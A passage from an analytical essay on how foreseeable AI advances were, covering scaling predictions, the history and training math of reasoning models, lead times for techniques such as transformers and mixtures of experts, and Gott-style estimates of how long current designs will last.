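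The evidence supports the believers on the value of scale, and the sceptics on whether anyone foresaw the designs. The believers made a specific claim, that more computing power would keep improving neural networks, when most of the field disagreed. But the same emails would seem just as prophetic if the Dota agents had led to the best systems of 2026. OpenAI had a good reason to try many things at a large scale, and language worked best.

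Predictions made after GPT-3 are a fairer test, because the forecasters could not select them for having come true. In May 2022 Gwern wrote down his predictions for the next two years, and *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* includes his later notes on the results. The table adds outcomes where he gives none.

| Prediction in May 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Dense transformers will not grow beyond Google's PaLM (540 billion parameters) | Held, on public evidence; total sizes kept growing through mixtures of experts |
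| Generating video will mainly be a matter of computing power and engineering | Largely held |
| Neural networks will take over work on tables of data | Largely held, by his own judgement |
| The largest vision models will resist images designed to fool them, without special methods | Not shown; researchers mostly dropped the question |
| DeepMind may scale up Gato into a general agent | Did not happen; Google moved its researchers to Gemini |
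| Large companies will not let the public use powerful models directly | Wrong within six months, when ChatGPT came out |

Gwern calls the last of these his most important mistake. He was better at predicting what networks would be able to do than what companies would do with them, as one would expect if the scaling hypothesis is useful only as a theory of networks. The list is still weak evidence, because he gave few probabilities, he graded much of it himself, and nobody with the opposite view answered the same questions.

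One of his predictions is still open, and its outcome would help decide between the two readings more than most. He expected *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning during use without losing old skills, to appear by itself once developers kept training large models on new data. He later noted that research supports this but that nobody yet uses it in practice. If it happens with existing methods, the strong scaling hypothesis will have a success that its supporters predicted. If it takes a new kind of memory or a different training objective, DeepMind's old view of separate parts will look more plausible.

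The believers in scale no longer agree. Amodei says he still holds the hypothesis in his memo. Sutskever said in November 2025 that he doubted another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and that the field had returned to an age of research. If their success came from a theory, they now draw opposite conclusions from it, and their shared record up to GPT-3 is no basis for choosing between them.

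## How foreseeable reasoning models were

Kaplan's curve and the Chinchilla formula relate a model's loss to its size and to the amounts of text and computation used to train it. Neither has a term for how much computation the finished model uses on each answer. Developers made that quantity matter a great deal in reasoning models by changing how they trained them.

### Eight attempts at one problem

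Suppose a ferry carries 48 cars per crossing and makes 7 crossings a day, but fog cancels 2 crossings on Sunday. How many cars can it carry that week? A pretrained model has been trained on many worked solutions and can write something that looks like one. The developer has it write eight attempts, which differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A correct attempt starts with 49 crossings, subtracts 2, and multiplies 47 by 48 to get 2,256. Another leaves out the cancellations and ends with 2,352. A program compares each final number with the stored answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

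Reinforcement learning then makes the successful attempts more likely. The method DeepSeek used for its R1 model scores each attempt against the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation,

where r_i is the reward for attempt i. If two of the eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Leaving out some safeguards against large steps, training moves each weight w in proportion to

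Σ_i A_i ∂ ln π(y_i) / ∂w,

where π(y_i) is the probability the model gave to the whole text of attempt i. Every token of a right attempt becomes a little more likely, including the line about the fog. Nobody tells the model which line mattered. But over many thousands of problems, habits that tend to come before right answers, such as checking a product a second way, gain more than they lose.

If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem one time in five has an 83 per cent chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, but a model that solves it one time in a thousand has only a 0.8 per cent chance. The method therefore needs a model that is already fairly good, and a researcher who tried it on a weak one could easily have concluded that it did not work.

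By 2026 developers had extended the same loop to long tasks with tools. The model writes a command, software runs it and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. The check comes at the end, for example when a program's tests pass or fail. Moonshot used its 51 million virtual machines to train Kimi K3 on tasks of this kind. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity to run models on such agentic work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

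### Where the parts came from

AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning, and a tree search used both to look ahead. In 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Zero, repeated a cycle in which the search found better moves than the network did alone, and training taught the network to suggest those moves directly. The final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, a gap at which the weaker player can expect to win about one game in 200,000. Anyone who followed computer Go could see how much stronger computation during play made these programs, but language has no list of legal moves to search and no winner to learn from.

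For language, the corresponding idea was to have the model write out its working. MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* traces it to research on written explanations in 2017. Users of GPT-3 came across it in July 2020, many of them through the text game AI Dungeon. Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* recounts that the model failed at multiplication when asked directly, but could often do it in a fictional dialogue where a character worked step by step. In *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, one user got two copies of the model to add up a list, one removing the first item and the other keeping the running total. A reader suspected that the human was doing some of the work.

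According to Gwern, working in small written steps helps because errors multiply over the steps of a problem, and small steps are easier to get right. Pretrained models rarely work this way unprompted, because people rarely publish their working. He says the trick "was not predicted but discovered empirically after model release".

In 2021 a team at OpenAI had GPT-3 write 100 solutions to each of a set of school maths problems and trained a second model to pick the best, which raised the score from 33 to 55 per cent. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google raised the score of a larger model, PaLM, on the same test from 18 to 57 per cent by putting eight worked examples in its prompt, without further training.

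Two months later Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, short for "self-taught reasoner". They had a model write out its reasoning on many problems, trained it on the attempts that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. When the model failed, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led there. On a test of common sense, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 72.5 per cent, against 60 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, and about matched a fine-tuned GPT-3 that was 30 times larger. On the school maths problems it reached only 10.7 per cent. STaR contained most of the method later used to train reasoning models, but its maths scores gave sceptics little reason to be impressed.

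A correct answer can also come from bad reasoning, for instance when two mistakes cancel out. In 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI therefore collected 800,000 human judgements of individual reasoning steps and trained a model to score each step. When they used this model to choose among many attempts at harder maths problems, the chosen answer was right 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for a scorer trained only on final answers.

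OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced o1 in September 2024. On AIME, an exam for strong American high-school mathematicians, GPT-4o averaged 12 per cent (9 per cent in the announcement's appendix) and o1 averaged 74 per cent. Accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per answer. The gains were largest on tasks where a program can check the answer, and human judges did not prefer the preview version of o1 for some writing tasks.

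OpenAI kept o1's method secret, and outsiders tried to infer it from what Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* calls "somewhat generic paragraphs". In January 2025 DeepSeek published its own method with R1. An experimental version, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with rewards only for a correct final answer and the right format. Its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent, and its responses grew longer, though DeepSeek had not asked for this. DeepSeek also tried scoring individual steps and searching a tree of possible continuations, but reported both as unsuccessful. The first published method that worked at this level therefore used neither of these techniques, which were among the best known.

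### Kokotajlo's story of the years to 2026

The most detailed early forecast is a piece of fiction, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). Published on 6 August 2021, 14 months after GPT-3, it describes the next five years one year at a time. Kokotajlo expected reality to diverge from the story quickly. The "bureaucracies" in it are programs that combine many calls to a model, each with its own job. The table includes only the parts of the story that concern design.

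| Year in the story | What he described | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Models fine-tuned as chatbots; the first bureaucracies | Both appeared that year |
| 2024 | Models write "notes-to-self", but wander off into gibberish even after fine-tuning | Too pessimistic by the autumn, when o1 came out |
| 2025 | Running models for longer before they answer matters more than making them bigger | Largely right |
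| 2025 | Developers build a pretrained transformer into a larger system and tune the whole with reinforcement learning | Right about the reinforcement learning; the first reasoning models were single networks |
| 2025 and 2026 | The training takes place in games, beginning with the negotiation game Diplomacy | Wrong; developers used maths, coding and web research |

The phrase "in bureaucracies of various designs" deserves modest credit on its own, because many ways of running a model longer would have fit it. But the forecast as a whole would have been wrong if progress had come mainly from larger models, or if reinforcement learning had remained useful only for refining how chatbots behaved in conversation.

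*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions from the story for the years 2022 to 2024, but not the 2025 passages, which matter most for reasoning models. It rates 19 as right, 9 as ambiguous or partly right and 7 as wrong, according to its yearly rows (the row of totals contains two addition errors). The grader spent about an hour on it and relied mostly on intuition. He thought the technical claims had done better than the social ones.

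Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says of Kokotajlo, "He got it all right," and then lists exceptions, such as an AI learning to play Diplomacy well three years earlier than he predicted. This praise is not independent, because the post introduces a new forecast that the blog's author helped Kokotajlo write.

In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo calls the part of his 2021 story about games "totally wrong" and says he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. He says he worked by asking what the obvious next step would be. A model that predicts text can be retrained to write it, and a model that writes text can use that text to work towards a better answer. He was recalling this years later, but the story does contain these steps in this order, so its success was probably more than luck. He took his figures for computing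 costs largely from a forecast by Ajeya Cotra and added the sequence of designs himself.

### Trading training for thinking time

Four months before that story, Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, had measured how far computation during play can replace computation during training. He used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 small networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. He then varied how many positions some of them searched per move. Ten times more training had about the same effect as fifteen times more search. At that rate, a network with a hundredth of the training would need about 225 times as much search to play equally well.

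Jones had expected computation during play to be much "cheaper" than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them. Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the 2020 scaling laws paper, had suggested the test, so he was thinking about this trade-off by early 2021. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports similar gains from training in Connect Four and Pentago. But Jones made no claim about language models, and his results came from Hex, where a program can always determine who has won.

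In July 2023, *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, extended the question to language. It estimated that for most language tasks, 10 to 100 times more computation per answer could make up for about ten times less training. The estimate has held up in at least one later comparison. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that a reasoning model with ten times less training computation needed 1.6 million tokens, instead of 111,300, to score 70 per cent on a test of graduate-level science. MIRI describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, although it is a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders. Either figure is within the predicted range.

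Villalobos and Atkinson were less successful at foreseeing design. They treated step-by-step reasoning as either on or off, so they could not fit a curve to it. They did see the value of automatic checking, suggesting that where a program can verify answers, a developer could usefully generate up to a million times more attempts and reduce training compute by a factor of a thousand or more. They had little confidence in this estimate and expected few economically important tasks to be checkable this way. They also treated generating more attempts only as a way to use a finished model, although STaR had shown 16 months earlier that successful attempts could be used to train a model to need fewer of them.

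They expected cost to lead companies to keep computation per answer low in public products, and to reserve the more capable, expensive versions for a few users or for their own research. They estimated that if 300 million people each sent one query a day, a year of answers from a model like GPT-3 would take roughly ten times as much computation as its training. Yet 14 months later OpenAI put a preview of o1 into ChatGPT. It limited how often subscribers could use the model, so the argument about cost was partly right, but customers turned out to be willing to pay for longer answers.

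### Forecasts based on pretraining alone

Most quantitative forecasts of the time left this subject out. Cotra's 2020 forecast, for instance, centred on how much computation was needed to train a model that could transform the economy. In December 2023, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* stated that the forecasting literature had paid "little focus" to improvements that developers make after the initial training.

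OpenAI came close to testing how much the omission mattered in February 2025, when it released GPT-4.5, then its largest pretrained model, without training it to reason at length. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4.5 solved 36.7 per cent of the AIME problems, up from 9.3 per cent for GPT-4o, but the small reasoning model o3-mini solved 87.3 per cent. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, GPT-4.5 scored 62.5 per cent and o3-mini 15 per cent. The SimpleQA result supports Villalobos and Atkinson's decision to exclude tasks that need specific factual knowledge from their estimate.

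A forecaster who extrapolated from pretraining in 2020 would have been right that it would keep helping, but would have badly underestimated how good models would become at mathematics and programming. This error is more understandable because reinforcement learning depends on the pretrained model. The rewards had little to reinforce until pretraining had produced models that could solve a fair share of hard problems.

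### How early someone could have described the recipe

On the day OpenAI announced o1, Jason Rute, who works on automated theorem proving, wrote in the thread *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (van Doorn, 2024) that o1's approach was "very reminiscent" of what already worked for formal proofs. His field had an early advantage because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. In September 2020, Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI published GPT-f, a language model that searched for such proofs, and proposed to keep improving it by training it on the proofs it found. Two months earlier, GPT-3's users had begun asking it to work step by step. A reader who combined these ideas at the end of 2020 could have described a model that learns from its own checked reasoning, but would have had no evidence yet that this would work outside formal mathematics.

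By the end of 2022, a well-informed person could have given the recipe a substantial probability. The evidence included STaR and work by a DeepMind team led by Jonathan Uesato, which had rewarded a language model for correct final answers to school maths problems. The remaining doubt was mainly about how far the recipe would scale.

By mid-2023, building a reasoning model was close to being a public plan. In June, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told *Wired* that Gemini would combine the strengths of systems like AlphaGo with those of language models. When Noam Brown, who had built poker programs, joined OpenAI the next month, he wrote that he wanted a general version of the search used in games, even if answers became a thousand times more expensive. Both men were describing what they hoped to build, and neither gave a probability. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya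 & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an investor calls the combination of language models with AlphaGo's kind of learning a "holy grail" for many laboratories, but the remark came after o1 had succeeded, so it is weak evidence by itself. According to *o1* (2024), Brown said when the model came out that it "thinks for seconds" and that OpenAI was aiming for hours, days and even weeks.

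None of these forecasts described how simple the working version would be. Kokotajlo imagined a system with many learned parts, and Brown and Hassabis based their forecasts on search programs. Even after o1's release, Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter listed AlphaZero-style search among several possible explanations of how it worked. In R1 a single text replaces the search tree, because the model has learned to try an approach, notice a mistake and start again within the same attempt.

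The published evidence on whether to reward final answers or individual reasoning steps was mixed. Uesato's team had found that both methods got about as many problems right. Lightman's team then found a clear advantage for scoring steps, using harder problems and a stronger model, and a careful reader in 2023 would have given this later result more weight. A safety researcher who followed it would have prepared to inspect a separate network that judged each step. R1 instead produces one long text for her to read, and whether such texts can be trusted became a separate safety question.

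## How long techniques take to become dominant

By 2025 most frontier systems were reasoning models. A safety researcher who read the STaR paper in March 2022 had about three years to prepare for them, while one who wasn't convinced until o1 was released had about one year.

Every technique that succeeds has a date of first publication, a date when some result persuades specialists that it works, and a date when it becomes dominant, meaning that most frontier systems use it. Its *lead time* is the time from publication to dominance, and its *warning* is the part of that time after the persuasive result. The warning is more useful to a safety researcher, because before that result the technique is hard to tell apart from the many others in the journals.

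Use in most frontier systems is a demanding standard for a technique to meet. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023), in *Who is leading in AI?*, checked which techniques the ten largest publicly documented language models of mid-2023 had adopted. They credited 22 techniques to Google, OpenAI and Meta and counted 87 adoptions out of a possible 220. The average technique was therefore used in only about four of the ten models, even though the list excluded techniques that none of them used.

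### Wissner-Gross's six breakthroughs

*Datasets Over Algorithms*, a short 2016 Edge essay by the physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross, compares the ages in years of the algorithm and the dataset behind each of six famous results.

| Breakthrough | Algorithm | Gap | Dataset | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition, 1994 | Hidden Markov model, 1984 | 10 | Spoken newspaper articles, 1991 | 3 |
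| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | NegaScout search, 1983 | 14 | 700,000 grandmaster games, 1991 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation, 2005 | Statistical translation, 1988 | 17 | Text from Google's web and news pages, 2005 | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 1991 | 20 | Wikipedia and similar sources, 2010 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet nears human accuracy on photographs, 2014 | Convolutional network, 1989 | 25 | ImageNet, 2010 | 4 |
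| DeepMind's program matches people at 29 Atari games, 2015 | Q-learning, 1992 | 23 | A collection of over 50 Atari games, 2013 | 2 |

The algorithms behind major AI advances were 18.2 years old on average at the time of the advance, and the datasets were 2.7 years old. Wissner-Gross suggested that published algorithms often go unused until somebody collects the right data.

He dates the algorithms and the datasets by different rules. In five of the six cases he writes that the system used "a variant of" the algorithm, and he dates it from the original version. But he dates several datasets from their latest edition. Watson's copy of Wikipedia, for example, was a year old, though Wikipedia had started in 2001. If one instead dates GoogLeNet's method from AlexNet in 2012, the Atari program's from DeepMind's first deep Q-learning paper in 2013, and Wikipedia from its founding, the algorithms'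 average age is 10.8 years and the datasets' is 4.2. These dates are no more correct than his, but they reduce the ratio between the two averages from nearly seven to under three.

His choice of cases also makes the gaps seem to grow over time. All six algorithms date from 1983 to 1992, while the breakthroughs are spread over 21 years, so the later breakthroughs were almost bound to use older algorithms. The speech result is also doubtful, given how many words such systems still got wrong in 2011, but leaving it out hardly changes the averages.

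Even if the dates were exact, a short gap between a dataset and a success would not show that the lack of the dataset had delayed progress. ImageNet and the Atari collection were also the tests on which the programs succeeded, so those successes could not have come before the datasets. People also tend to collect data when they expect computers to be able to use it. The table might look much the same if slow computers had been the only obstacle.

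Wissner-Gross thought that, given the right data, existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to pass standardised exams "in a few years". Language models were passing such exams by 2023, but they were transformers, which did not exist when he wrote, and they ran on much faster hardware.

### Data, computing power and algorithms

Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez (2024), in *How Small is Big Enough?*, name two bottlenecks for deep learning. There was too little training data from the 1990s, and too little computing power to use it until the 2010s. Their main example is CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs in ten categories. Graduate students did most of the labelling around a summer school in 2008, under Geoffrey Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Vinod Nair.

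CIFAR-10 was small enough for a personal computer, so researchers could try out designs on it before moving to ImageNet. Souza and colleagues say AlexNet was developed this way. The dataset was released in 2009, three years before AlexNet's win, which is in line with Wissner-Gross's figures, but the dataset's advantage was that it needed little computing power. The study should be read with some caution because the Canadian research institute that CIFAR-10 is named after helped pay for it.

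Others give algorithms more of the credit. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* uses about a hundred vision models to divide progress on ImageNet between algorithms, computing power and data. It estimates that every nine months, better algorithms contributed as much as a doubling of computing power. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the algorithms were complete in 1989 and lacked only photographs to train on.

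The forum post *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that the usual way of measuring algorithmic progress credits algorithms with gains from better training data, because it counts any improvement not explained by computing power as "algorithmic". Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* extends Wissner-Gross's argument to four breakthroughs from AlexNet onwards, and says that each opened up a new source of data.

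The dispute affects how to interpret a long lead time, because a 20-year wait for faster computers is little evidence of how quickly researchers recognise a good idea. The LSTM, for example, needed more computing power and more text than anybody had in 1997.

### Dates for eight techniques

The dates below are judgements, and most could be a year or two earlier or later. For the older techniques, "dominant" means that most leading systems in the technique's own field used it. For convolutional networks, for example, that field is image recognition.

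| Technique | First published | Persuasive result | Dominant | Lead time | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1989 | 2012, AlexNet | 2013 | 24 | 1 |
| LSTMs | 1997 | 2014, translation | 2016 | 19 | 2 |
| Attention | 2014 | 2014, translation | 2016 | 2 | 2 |
| Transformers | 2017 | 2018, GPT-1 and BERT | 2020 | 3 | 2 |
| Mixtures of experts | 1991 or 2017 | 2021, tests at Google | 2025 | 34 or 8 | 4 |
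| Learning from human preferences | 2017 | 2020, summaries | 2023 | 6 | 3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2017 | 2022, school maths | 2025 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek's sparse attention | 2025 | 2026, a rival adopts it | Not yet | At least 1 | Unknown |

Some of the choices in the table need explaining. In 2014 a group of LSTMs at Google outscored a phrase-based translation system. In 2020 OpenAI used human preferences to train a model whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones. The date for mixtures of experts relies on a newsletter article, ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*. It states that every major open-weight frontier model in 2025 and 2026 uses them. The makers of closed models have mostly not said whether theirs do. The last row relies on the same article, which reports that the Chinese company Zhipu AI built DeepSeek's sparse attention into its GLM-5 model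 in February 2026.

Mixtures of experts show how much the choice of start date matters. In 1991 Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and colleagues trained several small networks along with another network that set the weight given to each. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues introduced the version that modern developers use, which saves computation. Cottier and colleagues therefore date the technique from 2017, while Wissner-Gross used 1991 in the case of Watson.

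The average lead time of the seven techniques that became dominant is 13.7 years with 1991 as the start and 10.0 years with 2017. The median is 8 years either way, which is a good reason to prefer it in such a small sample.

Cottier and colleagues had similar trouble dating other techniques. They left out weight decay, a standard way to keep a network's weights small, because its history could go back to a 1943 paper. They date step-by-step reasoning from 2022, which would cut its lead time from eight years to three. Their reference for learning from human preferences is dated 2023, apparently because it cites a later version of a paper that first appeared in 2017. Using the 2023 date would give a lead time of zero.

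The average warning is only 2.4 years, however far back one traces an idea, but it depends on whom a result had to persuade. LSTMs won handwriting contests in 2009, and Shazeer's mixture of experts had the best single-model translation scores in January 2017. If those results count as persuasive, the warnings for these two techniques become seven and eight years, and the average rises to 3.7. But handwriting specialists who were convinced in 2009 had little reason to think that LSTMs would soon lead in translation.

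### Whether the gaps are shrinking

The more recent ideas in the table seem to have become dominant much faster. The three published before 2000 took 26 years on average, counting mixtures of experts from 1991, while the four published since 2014 took less than five.

Most of this drop could be an illusion, because a technique from 2014 cannot have had a lead time of 20 years by 2026. Suppose that nothing ever changes, and that every year researchers publish four techniques that will become dominant after 3, 8, 20 and 30 years. Someone who made a table in 2026 would find this:

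| Year of publication | Lead times already complete | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 3, 8, 20, 30 | 15.3 |
| 2000 | 3, 8, 20 | 10.3 |
| 2010 | 3, 8 | 5.5 |
| 2020 | 3 | 3.0 |

The measured average falls by four fifths, although the true lead times do not change. Ideas from 2010 with long lead times are missing from the average because they have not succeeded yet.

Sorting by the date of dominance avoids this problem. The four techniques that became dominant by 2020 had an average lead time of 12 years. The three that have become dominant since then had an average of 16 years if mixtures of experts date from 1991, or 7.3 years if they date from 2017. So one disputed date determines whether lead times have grown or shrunk. This sorting has its own bias, because researchers publish far more than they used to, so a larger share of all ideas is recent.

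There is still a good argument that some of the shrinkage is real. Fast graphics processors and huge amounts of online text already existed when the transformer appeared, whereas the LSTM had to wait for them. The warning times do not appear to be getting shorter. Ordered by when each technique became dominant, they rise from one or two years to three or four, though the dates are so rough that the increase may not be real.

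*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 techniques used to pretrain Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open models from 2024. Half of them date from June 2022 or later, so the typical technique was about two years old. But eight date from 2024 itself, so they were adopted within months. Barnett also notes that companies are more likely to cite their own work, and 5 of the 17 techniques he found in DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek. His list shows how soon one company used a technique, which is usually much sooner than most companies did.

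### Techniques that never became dominant

Every completed row in the table describes a technique that became dominant. This is the main flaw of such tables, because a forecaster has to choose among techniques before knowing which will succeed, and so needs to know what share of promising techniques become dominant.

It can be hard to tell which new techniques will become dominant, as the 2017 meeting of NIPS (now NeurIPS), the leading machine learning conference, shows. It accepted nearly 700 papers and gave best-paper awards to three, which were about poker, a statistical test, and a way to make learned models generalise better. None of the three became a standard part of frontier systems. Two other papers at the meeting introduced the transformer and the modern form of learning from human preferences, and neither won an award. A paper picked at random from those accepted would have had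 about a 0.3 per cent chance of being one of these two.

This is a harsh test, since most of the papers were not about improving large language models, and the prize committee was not trying to predict what companies would use. Even among techniques that clearly worked, few last. HLF Foundation's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore* mentions three face-detection algorithms that performed about equally well and all won awards. Only one, by Paul Viola and Michael Jones in 2001, is still widely covered in textbooks. The computer vision researcher Alexei Efros credits the breakthrough to better training data, which included pictures without faces.

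A fairer sample comes from Narang, Fedus and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*. They took modifications that other researchers had proposed for the transformer, rebuilt them in one codebase and tested them under the same conditions. Most made no meaningful difference. Their main table has 51 variants, some of them versions of the same idea. At least four have since become standard in some form: SwiGLU (a type of gated unit), RMSNorm, and two versions of the mixture of experts. That is

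4 / 51 ≈ 8 per cent.

The results also contained a useful clue. Fifteen variants finished pretraining with a lower loss than the ordinary transformer, and all four later winners were among them. Someone who had bet only on those 15 would have been right about

4 / 15 ≈ 27 per cent

of the time. The three lowest losses of all belonged to the two mixtures of experts and SwiGLU. A reader in February 2021 who simply took the top of the table would have done very well.

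The test was not entirely independent of the techniques it evaluated. Shazeer, a co-author, had invented SwiGLU and led the 2017 work on mixtures of experts. Narang and colleagues point out that several of the successful modifications came from the codebase they used for the tests. Their paper may also have helped spread the techniques that did well in it. The mixtures of experts also had three to five times as many parameters as the ordinary transformer, though they used only a fraction of them at each step.

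New optimisers succeed even less often. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2020) compared 15 popular optimisers in more than 50,000 training runs and found that none of the newer methods consistently beat Adam, which dates from 2014. Muon, which DeepSeek now uses for most of its network, came out four years after the comparison, so no one could have picked it from the results.

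Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise of Narang and colleagues with 19 newer modifications, on models of 1.2 billion parameters. Six seemed to help. But with 19 tests and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.62.

Only two gains remained after correcting for this. One of them, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts.

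The seven promising modifications that did train at the larger size all still beat the baseline. This suggests that a small experiment can show whether a change helps, but the smaller test was a poor guide to which change would help most. Softpick, the best at 1.2 billion parameters, came sixth at 3 billion, and the new leader had not shown a clear gain in the smaller test. A forecaster using such results would often pick the wrong winner, even if she could rule out most of the losers.

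She could also rule out a technique too early. Zhao and colleagues found that hyper-connections, the idea behind the four running totals in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, made the smaller model worse and the larger one impossible to train. They tested a simplified version and warned that some of the techniques that failed might become useful at larger scales.

Estimates of lead time are hard to correct for techniques that have yet to become dominant, because most techniques never do, and nobody can yet tell those from the ones that need another 15 years. Medical researchers have a standard correction for unfinished cases, which works because every patient dies eventually. They count a patient who is alive at the end of a ten-year study as having survived at least ten years.

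## Whether the next change of design can be foreseen

Techniques that already dominate are more like the medical patients, because each will presumably be displaced one day. Nobody knows when, but we know how long each has dominated so far. Large neural networks trained with gradient descent have dominated AI for 14 years, which might suggest that they will continue to do so for a good while yet.

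### What age alone suggests

In 1969 the astrophysicist Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He estimated how much longer it would stand by assuming only that his visit fell at a random moment in its life. That meant a 50 per cent chance that he had come during the middle half of its life, in which case it would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It fell 20 years after his visit.

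The same assumption gives a general rule. Suppose that something has lasted t years and that its total life will be L. If today is a random moment in that life, the fraction already over, t / L, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The thing lasts at least T more years if L is at least t + T, which means that the fraction is at most t / (t + T). The chance of that is

t / (t + T).

The table applies the rule to three features of frontier systems. Its last column runs to 2038. Toby Ord gave that year in Wiblin (2026) as his median date for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress.

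| Feature | Age in 2026 | Chance of lasting to 2031 | Chance of lasting to 2038 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning paradigm | 14 years | 74% | 54% |
| Dominance of the transformer | 7 years | 58% | 37% |
| Reasoning training | 2 years | 29% | 14% |

Each age depends on a judgement about when to start counting. The transformer's seven years are counted from 2019, between BERT and GPT-3. Reasoning training is two years old if counted from o1. Counting from when most frontier systems used it makes it only about one year old and lowers its chance of lasting to 2031 to 17 per cent.

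A different calculation, based on how often each level has changed, gives similar answers. Since 2012 the paradigm has not changed, the network family has changed once and the training recipe three times. Suppose that changes at each level come at random but at a steady rate, and that every rate seemed equally likely beforehand. After n changes in 14 years, the chance of five years without another is

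(14 / 19)^(n + 1),

or 74 per cent for the paradigm, 54 for the family and 29 for the recipe. The close match is partly luck, and both calculations draw on the same short history.

Gott's rule assumes that the person asking knows only how old the thing is. Gott warned against using it at a wedding, where the guests know that the marriage has just begun. People likewise ask about reasoning models partly because they are new, so the 29 per cent is too low as an estimate of the chance that developers will still use reinforcement learning on checkable problems in 2031. It may be about right for the chance that the recipe as a whole stays the same, since adding another important stage would count as a change.

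The paradigm's 74 per cent also looks a little low. Symbolic programs led AI for more than 30 years and statistical learning for about 20, so a paradigm that lasted 19 years would not be unusual, although these are only two cases. The transformer's 58 per cent is too low if a hybrid that still needs some attention counts as a transformer, but probably too high if ordinary attention has to fill most of the layers, since Kimi K3 already falls outside that definition.

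The figures are also linked, because the transformer would be unlikely to survive the end of deep learning. If deep learning lasts to 2031, the transformer's chance of lasting too rises to 58 / 74, or about 78 per cent.

### Chips, software and the price of a failed run

Sara Hooker's 2020 essay "The Hardware Lottery" argued that research ideas often win because they suit the chips and software of their time, whether or not they are the best ideas. The transformer now has chips and software designed for it. In 2024 the start-up Etched announced a chip that can run transformers and almost nothing else. FlashAttention, a program that Tri Dao and colleagues released in 2022, computes ordinary attention much faster by moving less data in and out of a processor's slower memory. A new design has to compete with transformers that already benefit from this work.

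It also has to persuade somebody to pay for a large test. Sasha Rush said on the CS224U podcast in October 2022 that companies have to plan very large models years ahead, so they would probably avoid major changes even if a better architecture existed. Suppose that a new design would save a fifth of the cost of a $1 billion training run, but would waste the whole run if it failed. With a chance of failure q, the company breaks even when

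(1 − q) × 200 million = q × 1,000 million,

which gives q = 1/6. An engineer who is 80 per cent sure that the new design will work should still advise against it.

Companies can lower that risk by testing a new design on a smaller model first, as Moonshot did with its linear attention before building K3. Today's chips also give attention less of an advantage over other designs than they seem to, because graphics processors are good at multiplying matrices, whatever the matrices are for. Dao also helped to develop Mamba, a state-space model, and in 2024 he and Albert Gu rearranged its calculations so that most of them became matrix multiplications. Current hardware favours any network that can process a whole text in parallel, not just the transformer.

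Another reason to expect the transformer to persist is that developers tend to incorporate successful rivals into it, as they have with linear attention in existing hybrids. The question *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, counts a new architecture only if it is "at least as different from Transformers as Transformers are from RNNs". Developers could replace one part after another for decades without ever making a single change that large.

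### What Altman, LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever expect

Dubach reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told students he would bet on a new architecture "as big of a gain as transformers were over LSTMs". That would be a new network family, but it would not change the learning paradigm. Altman gave no date.

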